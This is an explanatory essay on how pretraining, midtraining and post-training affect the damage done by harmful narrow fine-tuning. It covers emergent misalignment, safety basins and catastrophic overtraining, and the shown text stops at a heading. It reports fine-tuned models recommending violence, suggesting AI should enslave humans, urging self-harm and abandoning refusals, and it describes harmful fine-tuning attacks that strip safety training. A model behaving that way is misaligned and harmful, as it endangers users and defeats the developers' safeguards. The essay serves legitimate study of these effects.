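# Why Earlier Training Stages Change How Much Harmful Narrow Fine-Tuning Damages a Language Model

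## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Harmful narrow fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a small dataset from a single domain, such as programming or medical advice, in which the answers are harmful or wrong. It can make the model worse well outside that domain. The model may lose skills, stop refusing dangerous requests, or start giving hostile answers to harmless questions. The amount of damage varies greatly between models, and researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that a model's earlier training changes how much damage the harmful data does.

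The variation persists when researchers hold the procedure fixed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight publicly downloadable models on thirteen harmful datasets, using the same recipe throughout. They scored the rise in bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. These models differ in size, architecture, data and safety training, so the comparison can't show which differences cause the variation. To attribute an effect to earlier training, an experimenter has to take one architecture, vary a single earlier stage, and then fine-tune every version on the same harmful data. Such controlled experiments deserve more weight than comparisons of released models.

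### How a model acquires a history

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in gradient steps. At each step, the training program feeds in a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments.

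Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict general text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected or synthetic documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition and uses it broadly for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruct model, the kind people chat with. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from choices between answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes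 as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a recent open release whose largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, followed by 13.3 days of post-training. The boundaries between these stages are blurry. The team put records of software agents at work, already in chat format, into midtraining, so the model had been trained on text from something like an assistant well before post-training began.

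A harmful fine-tuning run is tiny by comparison. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the best-known experiment of this kind with 5,400 programming examples in batches of 128, or 43 gradient steps.

Most such runs use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *A* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *B* with *r* rows and *n* columns. The model then runs on *W* plus a scaled copy of the product *AB*. The number *r* is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32, a common setting in this research, adjusts about 262,000.

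The fine-tuning method affects the damage. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. They found that LoRA learned the new subject less well but better preserved performance on tasks outside that subject. Full fine-tuning made changes whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA settings. A model that looks robust under LoRA might therefore look less robust under full fine-tuning, and studies that use different methods are hard to compare.

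LoRA reduces catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", in work cited by *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026). The usual explanation, found in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), is that updates for the new data overwrite weights that the old tasks needed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a rival explanation from Kotha and colleagues, that fine-tuning skews the model's inference of the task but leaves the ability itself in place. Both explanations predict the same bad test score, but they imply very different prospects for recovering the ability.

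### The insecure-code experiment

Interest in how narrow data damages a model broadly comes largely from one experiment, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. They described the results in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

The training set contained 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asks for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without warning the user. To avoid other hints that the code was insecure, the researchers removed all comments, inspected variable names and searched for words related to security, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the paper. After training, the model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site.

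That result was intended, but the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were a surprise. The researchers sampled its free-form answers to eight such questions and had another language model score each one for alignment and coherence. One question asked how to make a quick buck, and another offered to fulfil a single wish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending violence or suggesting that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts that appears after harmful narrow fine-tuning.

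The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after the fact because the answers were interesting. On a further 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. The lower rate is the better guide to how often the model misbehaves in general. Betley and colleagues replied to a referee that exact rates matter little, since they vary with the model and the prompt, and that the experiment was meant to show that the effect exists. That is a fair defence of a discovery, but it is weaker when comparing two models with different training histories, because the whole argument then rests on the size of the effect.

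Two controls narrowed down the cause. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming data alone was not the cause. A copy trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it, also showed no misalignment on the standard questions. This suggested that the misaligned model had generalised from the bad faith of the answers. The educational control is now weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, so a model can pass the standard questions and still be misaligned.

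Other groups have reproduced the main result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained it with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects left the model aligned.

The follow-up most relevant to training history found the effect in base models, which have had no post-training, so the effect does not require post-training. The outcome depended heavily on the template that marks who is speaking in the fine-tuning data. When the template labelled the code as coming from an "assistant", Betley and colleagues measured 58.2% misaligned answers after insecure code and 2.6% after secure code. When it labelled the code as coming from a second anonymous user, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%.

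A *Nature* referee complained that the base-model test, which had the model fill in a template for a small web application, resembled the training data too closely to count. The authors replied that many of the bad answers had nothing to do with code vulnerabilities. One told a bored user to hurt themselves. The reply seems right, but an answer inside a code template is still a weaker test than an ordinary conversation. The authors concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of post-training, does not cause the effect. Their data don't show whether post-training makes it larger or smaller. The tenfold gap between the two templates is also informative, because the base model learned whatever it associated with the word "assistant" before any post-training.

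### What counts as damage

People use "damage" for at least three outcomes, and a model can have one without the others. One is loss of capability, where the model gets worse at tasks such as arithmetic, factual questions or following instructions. Another is loss of refusals, where the model starts complying with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. A third is broad misalignment, where the model produces harmful output even though the user asked for nothing harmful.

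Betley and colleagues had to defend the distinction between lost refusals and misalignment because a referee thought earlier work on refusals already explained their result. They showed that a comparison model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved very differently from the insecure-code model. They classed the comparison model as a misuse risk and the insecure-code model as a misalignment risk.

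A model can also lose its refusals while keeping its skills. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a small, safety-trained Llama 2 model was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts, with a growing share of harmful examples mixed in. As that share rose, the model's answers to harmful questions became substantially more harmful, while its accuracy at the sentiment task hardly changed.

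Capability loss can also be mistaken for misalignment. A model that has forgotten a fact gives a false answer, and a grader may mark that answer as deceptive. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following separately, and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose. Ministral-3-14B, the worst performer in their comparison, was flagged, so part of its misalignment score may reflect lost capability.

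Vulnerability, or how much a fixed later training run worsens a model, can also be measured in more than one way. One measure is the final level, which is how well the model behaves when the run ends. Another is the drop, which is how far the model fell from its starting level. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, because a model that starts out better may drop further and still finish at a higher level.

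The drop itself can be measured on different scales. Domingues and colleagues divide the change in a model's misbehavior rate by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* after, its shift is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). A rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 40% to 70% both give a shift of 0.5, though the first is 45 percentage points and the second is 30. Whether one model "degraded more" than another can therefore depend on which of these quantities the researchers computed.

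The last measure is speed, which is the number of gradient steps or examples it takes to reach a given level of damage. A single test at the end of training cannot reveal it. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, misalignment stayed near zero until about step 8 of 40 and then rose steeply. If the run had stopped at step 8, the model would have looked almost invulnerable, even though it had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task.

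All three measures need a matched benign fine-tune for comparison, because any fine-tuning disturbs a model. The benign fine-tune is a second copy of the same model, trained in the same way on harmless answers, ideally to the same prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that benign fine-tuning alone raised harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore define emergent misalignment as a statistically significant gap between the insecure-code copy and the secure-code copy.

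The control matters even more when comparing models with different training histories. Suppose extra midtraining makes a model deteriorate more after harmful fine-tuning. Without a benign run for each version, we can't tell whether the midtraining made the model sensitive to harmful content or just easier for any fine-tuning to change. Good controls are also hard to find. Domingues and colleagues found that the secure-code set shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code set, so even the original experiment compared two somewhat different collections of tasks. Twelve of their thirteen datasets have a control with identical prompts.

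### Measuring change inside the model

Several explanations of vulnerability are geometric. A model with *n* weights is a point in an *n*-dimensional space called weight space, and training traces a path through it. Weight distance is how far apart two models are in that space, usually measured as the Euclidean norm of the difference between their weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move a small distance from their current values.

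KL divergence compares models' outputs rather than their weights. It measures how much one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's, and is zero only when they match. A small change in weights can alter a model's output more than a large one does, so weight distance and KL divergence can give different answers about which fine-tuning run changed a model more.

### Five explanations

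One explanation is that earlier training leaves a model in a basin in the loss, a region of weight space where performance stays nearly constant, and that a short fine-tuning run can move the model out if the basin is small or has steep sides. Another is that models rebound, meaning that later training tends to reverse what post-training added and return behaviour towards what the far larger pretraining stage established. A related view is that values learned in pretraining are harder to remove than values added afterwards, although in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) all four models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, whatever their pretraining data. Wang and colleagues supply much of the evidence for a further explanation, that harmful narrow data strengthens a malicious persona the model could already represent. Earlier training would then matter because it determines which personas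 are available and which one the model adopts by default. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest instead that the length and learning rate of the harmful run matter more than earlier training. In five of seven affected runs, they could avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned of the task.

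## The view that earlier training sets how far the weights can move safely

On this view, each stage of training leaves a model's weights inside a region where certain abilities hold, and later training damages those abilities when it moves the weights out of that region. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that pretraining produces a wide region for general language ability, and that alignment training then adds narrower regions near it for safety, mathematics and coding. Harmless fine-tuning that stays inside a region should therefore preserve the corresponding ability. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, similarly describe harmful fine-tuning as "dragging the model away from the safety basin".

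Testing this view requires some way of telling whether two sets of weights lie in the same region.

### The loss barrier

The usual test follows a straight line through weight space from one model to the other and measures the loss along the way. Halfway along, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. The loss barrier is the height of any rise on that line:

barrier = max *L*((1 − *λ*)*θ*₁ + *λθ*₂) − ½(*L*(*θ*₁) + *L*(*θ*₂))

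Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two models' weights, *L* is the loss, and the maximum is over *λ* from 0 to 1. Suppose the two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2, and the highest loss on the line between them is 2.9. The two models' average loss is 2.1, so the barrier is 0.8. Two models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually take this to mean that the models share a basin.

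The formula assumes that the two endpoints have nearly equal losses. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) includes this condition in the definition. Without it, the result can be misleading. For example, if the losses were 2.0 and 3.0 and the loss rose steadily between them, the formula would give a barrier of 0.5 even though the loss has no hump along the line.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test, with error rates in place of loss, to find out how early in training a network's final region is settled. They trained an image classifier for a number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies at the very start, the error at the peak of the barrier matched random guessing in all but the smallest network. Copies made a little later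 ended up linearly connected, starting at 1.5% and 3% of training in two small networks and at 16% and 20% in two larger ones.

Pretraining has a similar effect on fine-tuned models. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned two image models from the same pretrained weights and found no barrier between them. Two models trained without pretraining had a barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also finished closer together, with a weight distance of 178 after training on a set of clip-art images, compared with 822 for the pair without pretraining.

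Crisostomi partly explains why shared pretraining helps. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so two networks can compute much the same thing with weights that don't line up. Pretraining fixes an order, and every fine-tuned copy inherits it. A barrier between two models that don't share pretraining may therefore reflect only a difference in ordering.

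### Whether the old mechanism survives

Two models can have the same loss and still reach their answers in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the loss along the straight line between two models' weights can reveal this. It defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. For example, changing the background should not affect a classifier that recognises an aeroplane by its shape, but it will affect one that relies on the sky. The paper conjectures that two models must use different mechanisms if the loss rises along the line between them, even after their units are reordered. It shows this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supports it with experiments on larger networks.

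The researchers added a small box to photographs, placed so that its position gave away the correct label, and networks learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 clean photographs. In one network, for which 60% of the original training images had contained the box, ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on clean images without removing the reliance on the box. After fine-tuning, the network classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the researchers put the box back in random positions. When they kept the box in place and swapped the photograph underneath, the network still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

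Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned with a method that creates a barrier between the old weights and the new ones and trains the network to respond the same way to images with and without the box. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73.4%, and the network gave the label the box indicated only 8.75% of the time, which is about chance. A large learning rate could also produce a barrier and a change of mechanism. When every original image had contained the box, even gentle fine-tuning produced both, because the network had learned nothing else it could use on clean images.

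The conjecture is that two models use different mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. Lubana and colleagues accept that models with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected too, particularly if the mechanisms are about equally complex. Flat loss along the line between two models is therefore a reason to suspect that the old mechanism survives, but further tests are needed to establish whether it does.

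If safety training stays in the pretrained model's basin, the language model may keep its ways of producing harmful text. Its safety mechanism may likewise survive harmful fine-tuning that stays in the instruct model's basin. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this second possibility. It compares the loss surface for harmful content before and after fine-tuning and reports a structural difference of only 1.46%. However, this result describes the shape of the surface around a model and doesn't identify a surviving mechanism.

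### Which stages move a model to a new region

Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, ran the straight-line test on released language models, which are stacks of similar layers called blocks. Wang took an instruct model and moved one block at a time from its instruct weights to its base weights in ten steps, leaving the other blocks unchanged. At each step, Wang measured the loss on about 12,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In a second test, Wang moved all the blocks together. Wang also ran the same procedure on two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which were made from the Qwen2.5 base model by continued pretraining, a long further training run on text from their subject.

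| Model compared with its base | Largest rise, one block moved (nats) | Largest rise, all blocks moved (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.0004 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 0.0016 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.0062 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

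Loss is usually measured in nats. A rise of 0.0062 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.6% lower on average, while a rise of 9.09 nats means a probability nearly 9,000 times lower. For four of the instruct models, the loss barely changes along the path back to the base model, but moving a single block of the Coder model back to its base weights is enough to severely damage it.

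The simplest interpretation is that post-training usually leaves a model in the region where pretraining put it, while continued pretraining can move it to a new one. Wang did not test midtraining, so it is unclear which of these it does. K2-Horizon's 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining look more like continued pretraining than fine-tuning, at least by volume.

The evidence has gaps. All the specialised models come from one family, and Wang calls the findings suggestive. The figures also measure the rise from the loss of the instruct or specialised model, not from the average of the endpoints, so they are not strictly loss barriers. This matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the instruct model that failed, because its loss climbed from 3.22 at the instruct end to 5.91 at the base end without peaking in between. That result is also strange, since the base end had slightly lower loss in the other four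 pairs. The reason may be that the test moves only the blocks, and the base blocks work badly with the rest of the instruct model.

Other comparisons mostly support the plain reading. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between models trained with two very different post-training methods, evolution strategies and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), however, found a sharp rise in loss between two models that had learned to reason by different methods, one of which was DPO, a common form of preference training. The size of that rise is uncertain because the paper's loss measure is sensitive to answer length.

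These flat paths are a problem for the view. If a full round of post-training keeps a model in the region where it predicts Wikipedia text well, a harmful run of a few dozen gradient steps probably does too. Yet such a run can destroy the model's refusals, so the region that matters for harmful fine-tuning must be smaller.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues looked for such a region by moving the weights of four chat models forwards and backwards along a random direction. They scaled the direction so that a step of 1 matched the size of each layer's existing weights. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share it failed to refuse. In all four models the rate stayed near its original level for small steps and then jumped, almost like a step function, until the models' safety was gone. They named the region where the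 rate stayed nearly flat the safety basin.

To compare models they defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (*S*max − *S*(*α*)), for *α* drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, counting only points where *S*(*α*) < *S*max

*S*(*α*) is the attack success rate after a step of size *α*, and *S*max is 100. Suppose five sampled points have rates of 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100. Subtracting the first four rates from 100 gives safety margins of 100, 100, 90 and 40. The fifth point is excluded because every attack succeeds there. The score is the average of the four margins, 82.5.

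VISAGE leaves out the broken points, so it mainly measures how safe a model is inside its basin. It provides little information about the basin's width, which is how far the weights can move safely. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width in future work.

Llama-2-7B-chat had a VISAGE score of 85.32, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 had a score of 73.26. Both models come from the same Llama 2 base and differ in their post-training, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than most between released models. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score complied less often, as predicted, but the difference in compliance was small and both models had lost nearly all their refusals. Two models are also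 too few to show that VISAGE predicts vulnerability.

The fine-tuning data made a much larger difference. When Peng and colleagues added a hundred safe examples to the hundred harmful ones, the attack success rates were 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna, and the weights stayed inside the basin.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that many chat models receive before the conversation. Removing the prompt cut the VISAGE score of an early Mistral instruct model from 74.11 to 20.78, even though the weights at the centre of the basin stayed the same.

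### Separate basins for separate abilities

Chen and colleagues extended this mapping to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They added random noise to every weight and marked each answer as right or wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for knowledge and mathematics did not change until the noise reached a typical size of about 0.0015 per weight, and refusals held until 0.001. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.54 at a noise level of 0.0045, and to zero at 0.006.

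The flat floor appears only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. If the researchers measure likelihood instead, the surface curves smoothly, because a model can become less confident in an answer and still give it. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring method doesn't fully explain the basin, since noise inside it often changes the wording of an answer while the result stays correct.

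The safety basin was about as large as the basin for general ability in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, but much smaller in the Mistral model. They infer that Mistral's safety may be easier to lose. Ministral-3-14B came out worst in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, which fits, but this is weak evidence because it is a single result from a different model by the same company.

There is less evidence for the claim that pretraining creates a broad basin and alignment creates narrower ones. Chen and colleagues mapped only instruct and chat models, reasoning that base models can't hold the conversations their tests require, so they didn't observe this sequence. They did follow the pretraining of one small model, with 127 million parameters, and saw its basin widen as training went on, although other research links long pretraining to greater sharpness.

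Their best evidence of cause comes from an experiment on the same small model. They pretrained one copy normally and another with random noise added to the weights at each step, which widened its basin. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Loss on the pretraining text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary copy and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the copy with the wider basin, so changing an earlier stage reduced the damage from the same later training. The fine-tuning data were harmless and the damage was to capability, so the experiment doesn't show that a wider basin would protect a model's values.

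### Typical directions, worst-case directions and the bound

Chen and colleagues used random noise to test typical directions. They also searched for the direction that does the most damage for a given distance. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried in that direction. They compare this to adversarial examples in image recognition, where nearly all small changes to a picture are harmless but a few carefully chosen ones make the classifier mislabel it.

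Harmful fine-tuning falls between these extremes because it resembles a worst-case direction for safety and a typical one for knowledge, mathematics and coding. As the weights moved in the direction of a short fine-tuning run on harmful requests and compliant answers, the model's safety collapsed quickly, but its other abilities held up.

To limit the damage from any direction at all, they borrowed a result called randomized smoothing, which concerns a model's average score when noise is added to its weights. Let *p* be that average before fine-tuning, *σ* the size of the noise on each weight, and *D* the weight distance that fine-tuning covers. The average after fine-tuning, with the same noise, is then at least

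Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *D*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. This puts the view into mathematical form: earlier training determines *p* and how large *σ* can be, and together they fix how far the weights can move before the guarantee runs out. With *p* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.003, roughly the values for safety in Qwen2.5-7B, a move of 0.003 guarantees a score of at least 0.61. A move of 0.006 guarantees only 0.24, and at 0.01 the guarantee has shrunk to 0.02. Doubling *σ* while keeping *p* the same would double all these distances.

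Real training runs go much further than that, as the distances Chen and colleagues measured from Qwen2.5-7B's instruct weights make clear.

| Move from Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Weight distance |
|---|---|
| Edge of the guaranteed region | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
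| Back to the base model | 26 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Edge of the basin in typical directions | 251 |
| To Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

The edge of the basin is far away because a noise level of 0.003 on each of roughly seven billion weights adds up to a total distance of 251. The guarantee must hold even for a run that moves entirely in the worst direction, so it covers a distance about 25,000 times shorter. The Math model lies far outside the basin, which is consistent with Wang's result for a smaller version.

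Chen and colleagues conclude from the table that common fine-tuning always stays inside the basin. One of their own figures contradicts this, since a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model moved 359 from its starting point. The harmful run is a bigger problem for the view because it moved the shortest distance of all, about 1/3,500 of the way to the typical edge, but in a direction along which safety soon fails.

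### Fine-tuning does not move at random

The main objection to this view is that researchers map basins by moving the weights in random directions, whereas training follows the gradient. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given training path, so a basin can be wide in nearly every sampled direction and still end abruptly in the direction that harmful data pushes the weights. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of asymmetry, with safety surviving large moves along the direction that alignment training had taken but breaking down after small moves along a harmful one.

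Peng and colleagues acknowledge the problem. To plot a harmful run, they used the line from the model's starting weights to its final ones instead of random directions. The plot shows the weights leaving the safe region, but any line from a safe model to an unsafe one must leave that region somewhere. The plot doesn't show that the region's width in random directions affected when the weights left it.

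Chen and colleagues reply that, for harmless fine-tuning at least, random noise sets an upper limit on the damage, because training meant to improve a model should hurt it less than random changes would. One of their own small models is an exception. It was pretrained with a mild form of dropout (another way of adding noise during training), and it had a wider basin in random directions than the ordinary model but was damaged more by fine-tuning on code. At the highest noise level, its loss on the pretraining text was 4.97, against 7.41 for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, at the largest distance tested, its loss was 11.72, against 8.07.

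A better test measures the basin in the direction that training on the harmful data moves the weights. Chen and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5-7B, using gradients from the insecure-code dataset in the original emergent misalignment experiment and from its secure-code control to set two directions. Refusals failed after a much smaller move in the insecure-code direction, while general knowledge lasted about equally well in both. They present this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but they measured whether the model refused harmful requests, not whether it gave hostile answers to harmless questions. They also tested only one model, so the result can't be linked to training history.

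## How longer or sharper pretraining makes capabilities easier to damage

Controlled experiments show that an earlier stage of training can change how much a later one damages a model's capabilities. Researchers vary the length of pretraining or the learning rate schedule, then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, code or mathematics and measure how much general skill it loses.

### Catastrophic overtraining

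In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which more pretraining improves the base model but makes the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining and found it in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout pretraining.

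Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following. Before fine-tuning, scores on standard tests rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the one with 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no overall benefit after fine-tuning.

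The result depends on the fine-tuning task and perhaps on the model's size. When the researchers trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on the image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, although some language scores fell. They also saw no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may just need more tokens before overtraining appears. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model at 3 trillion has been trained on only about 430 per parameter.

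The checkpoints in the OLMo-1B comparison all come from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones differ in learning rate as well as in token count. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then measured the models' perplexity on unseen web text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

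Springer and colleagues' first test used no fine-tuning data. They added the same amount of random noise to the weights of every model of a given size, regardless of how long it had been pretrained. The noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Since random noise contains nothing about any task, a conflict between the old data and the new can't explain the result.

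As pretraining grew longer, perplexity after adding noise first fell and then rose. Early on, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise increased, so the noisy model improved too. Later, the base model's gains shrank while its sensitivity kept increasing, and the noisy model got worse. With more noise, perplexity began to rise after fewer pretraining tokens.

Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, perplexity rose more the longer a model had been pretrained. How far fine-tuning moved the weights depended mostly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining, so larger weight changes don't explain the extra damage to longer-trained models. Tuning the learning rate for each new task, as developers normally do, sometimes removed the problem. But for four of the six datasets in the main comparison, perplexity on web text still eventually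 rose with longer pretraining.

### Curvature and the cost of a step

Suppose a model has just one weight, and pretraining has left it at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the slope is zero. Moving the weight by a small step *s* raises the loss by about

½ × *κ* × *s*²

where *κ* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. A step of 0.3 costs 0.09 at curvature 2 and 0.36 at curvature 8. If longer pretraining lowered the base model's loss by 0.1 but raised the curvature from 2 to 8, the longer-trained model would start 0.1 ahead and finish 0.17 behind. Halving the step to 0.15 would bring the cost at curvature 8 back down to 0.09. This is why a low fine-tuning learning rate can hide overtraining, though the model may then learn less of the new task.

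A real model has billions of weights, and the curvature of its loss differs by direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates the rise in pretraining loss as half the squared distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, times the curvature in the direction they move. Adding random noise to the weights tests the average curvature over all directions, which can differ from the curvature in the fine-tuning direction. Random noise has the same weakness when used to map basins.

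The formula is reliable only for small changes. In models with about 30 million parameters, Springer and colleagues found that large changes did substantially more damage than the formula predicts. Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually overestimated the damage in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. Curvature can help explain why one model is more fragile than another, but it doesn't reliably predict how much capability either will lose.

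### When more pretraining must do harm

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining is inevitable under certain conditions in a system much simpler than a language model. It is a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, and learns to reproduce a target matrix. The target combines features of different strengths, given by its singular values. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns these features one at a time, strongest first.

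Learning a feature of strength *σ* lowers the loss by *σ*². It also gives random noise something new to disturb. If the matrices have *d* rows and columns and the noise on each weight has standard deviation *γ*, the extra cost is 2*dγ*²*σ*. The loss after noise therefore changes by

2*dγ*²*σ* − *σ*²

If 2*dγ*² equals 1 for the noise and the features have strengths 3, 2 and 0.5, learning the first feature changes the loss after noise by −6, the second by −2 and the third by +0.25. The third feature still improves the undisturbed network, but the fragility it adds outweighs that improvement once noise is applied. Every weaker feature also raises the loss after noise, so from that point on longer pretraining always increases it.

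For fine-tuning, the proof assumes that the new task uses the same features at different strengths. A feature the network never learned in pretraining stays at zero, which adds *σ*² to the loss on the pretraining task. Fine-tuning moves a learned feature from its old strength to the new one, which adds the square of the difference. Learning the feature therefore leads to a higher loss if the new strength is more than twice the old one. Springer and colleagues show that if the new task requires much greater strengths for all the features learned after some point, and nothing limits how far fine-tuning can move the network, then pretraining past that point makes the final result worse. They call such tasks "misaligned", a technical term that doesn't refer to harmful behaviour.

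A penalty on moving away from the pretrained network delays the turning point, but the network then learns the new task less well. The proof applies to linear networks and to a particular relation between the two tasks. It gives a reason to expect overtraining in language models, but doesn't show that it will eventually happen in every one.

### Token count or learning rate

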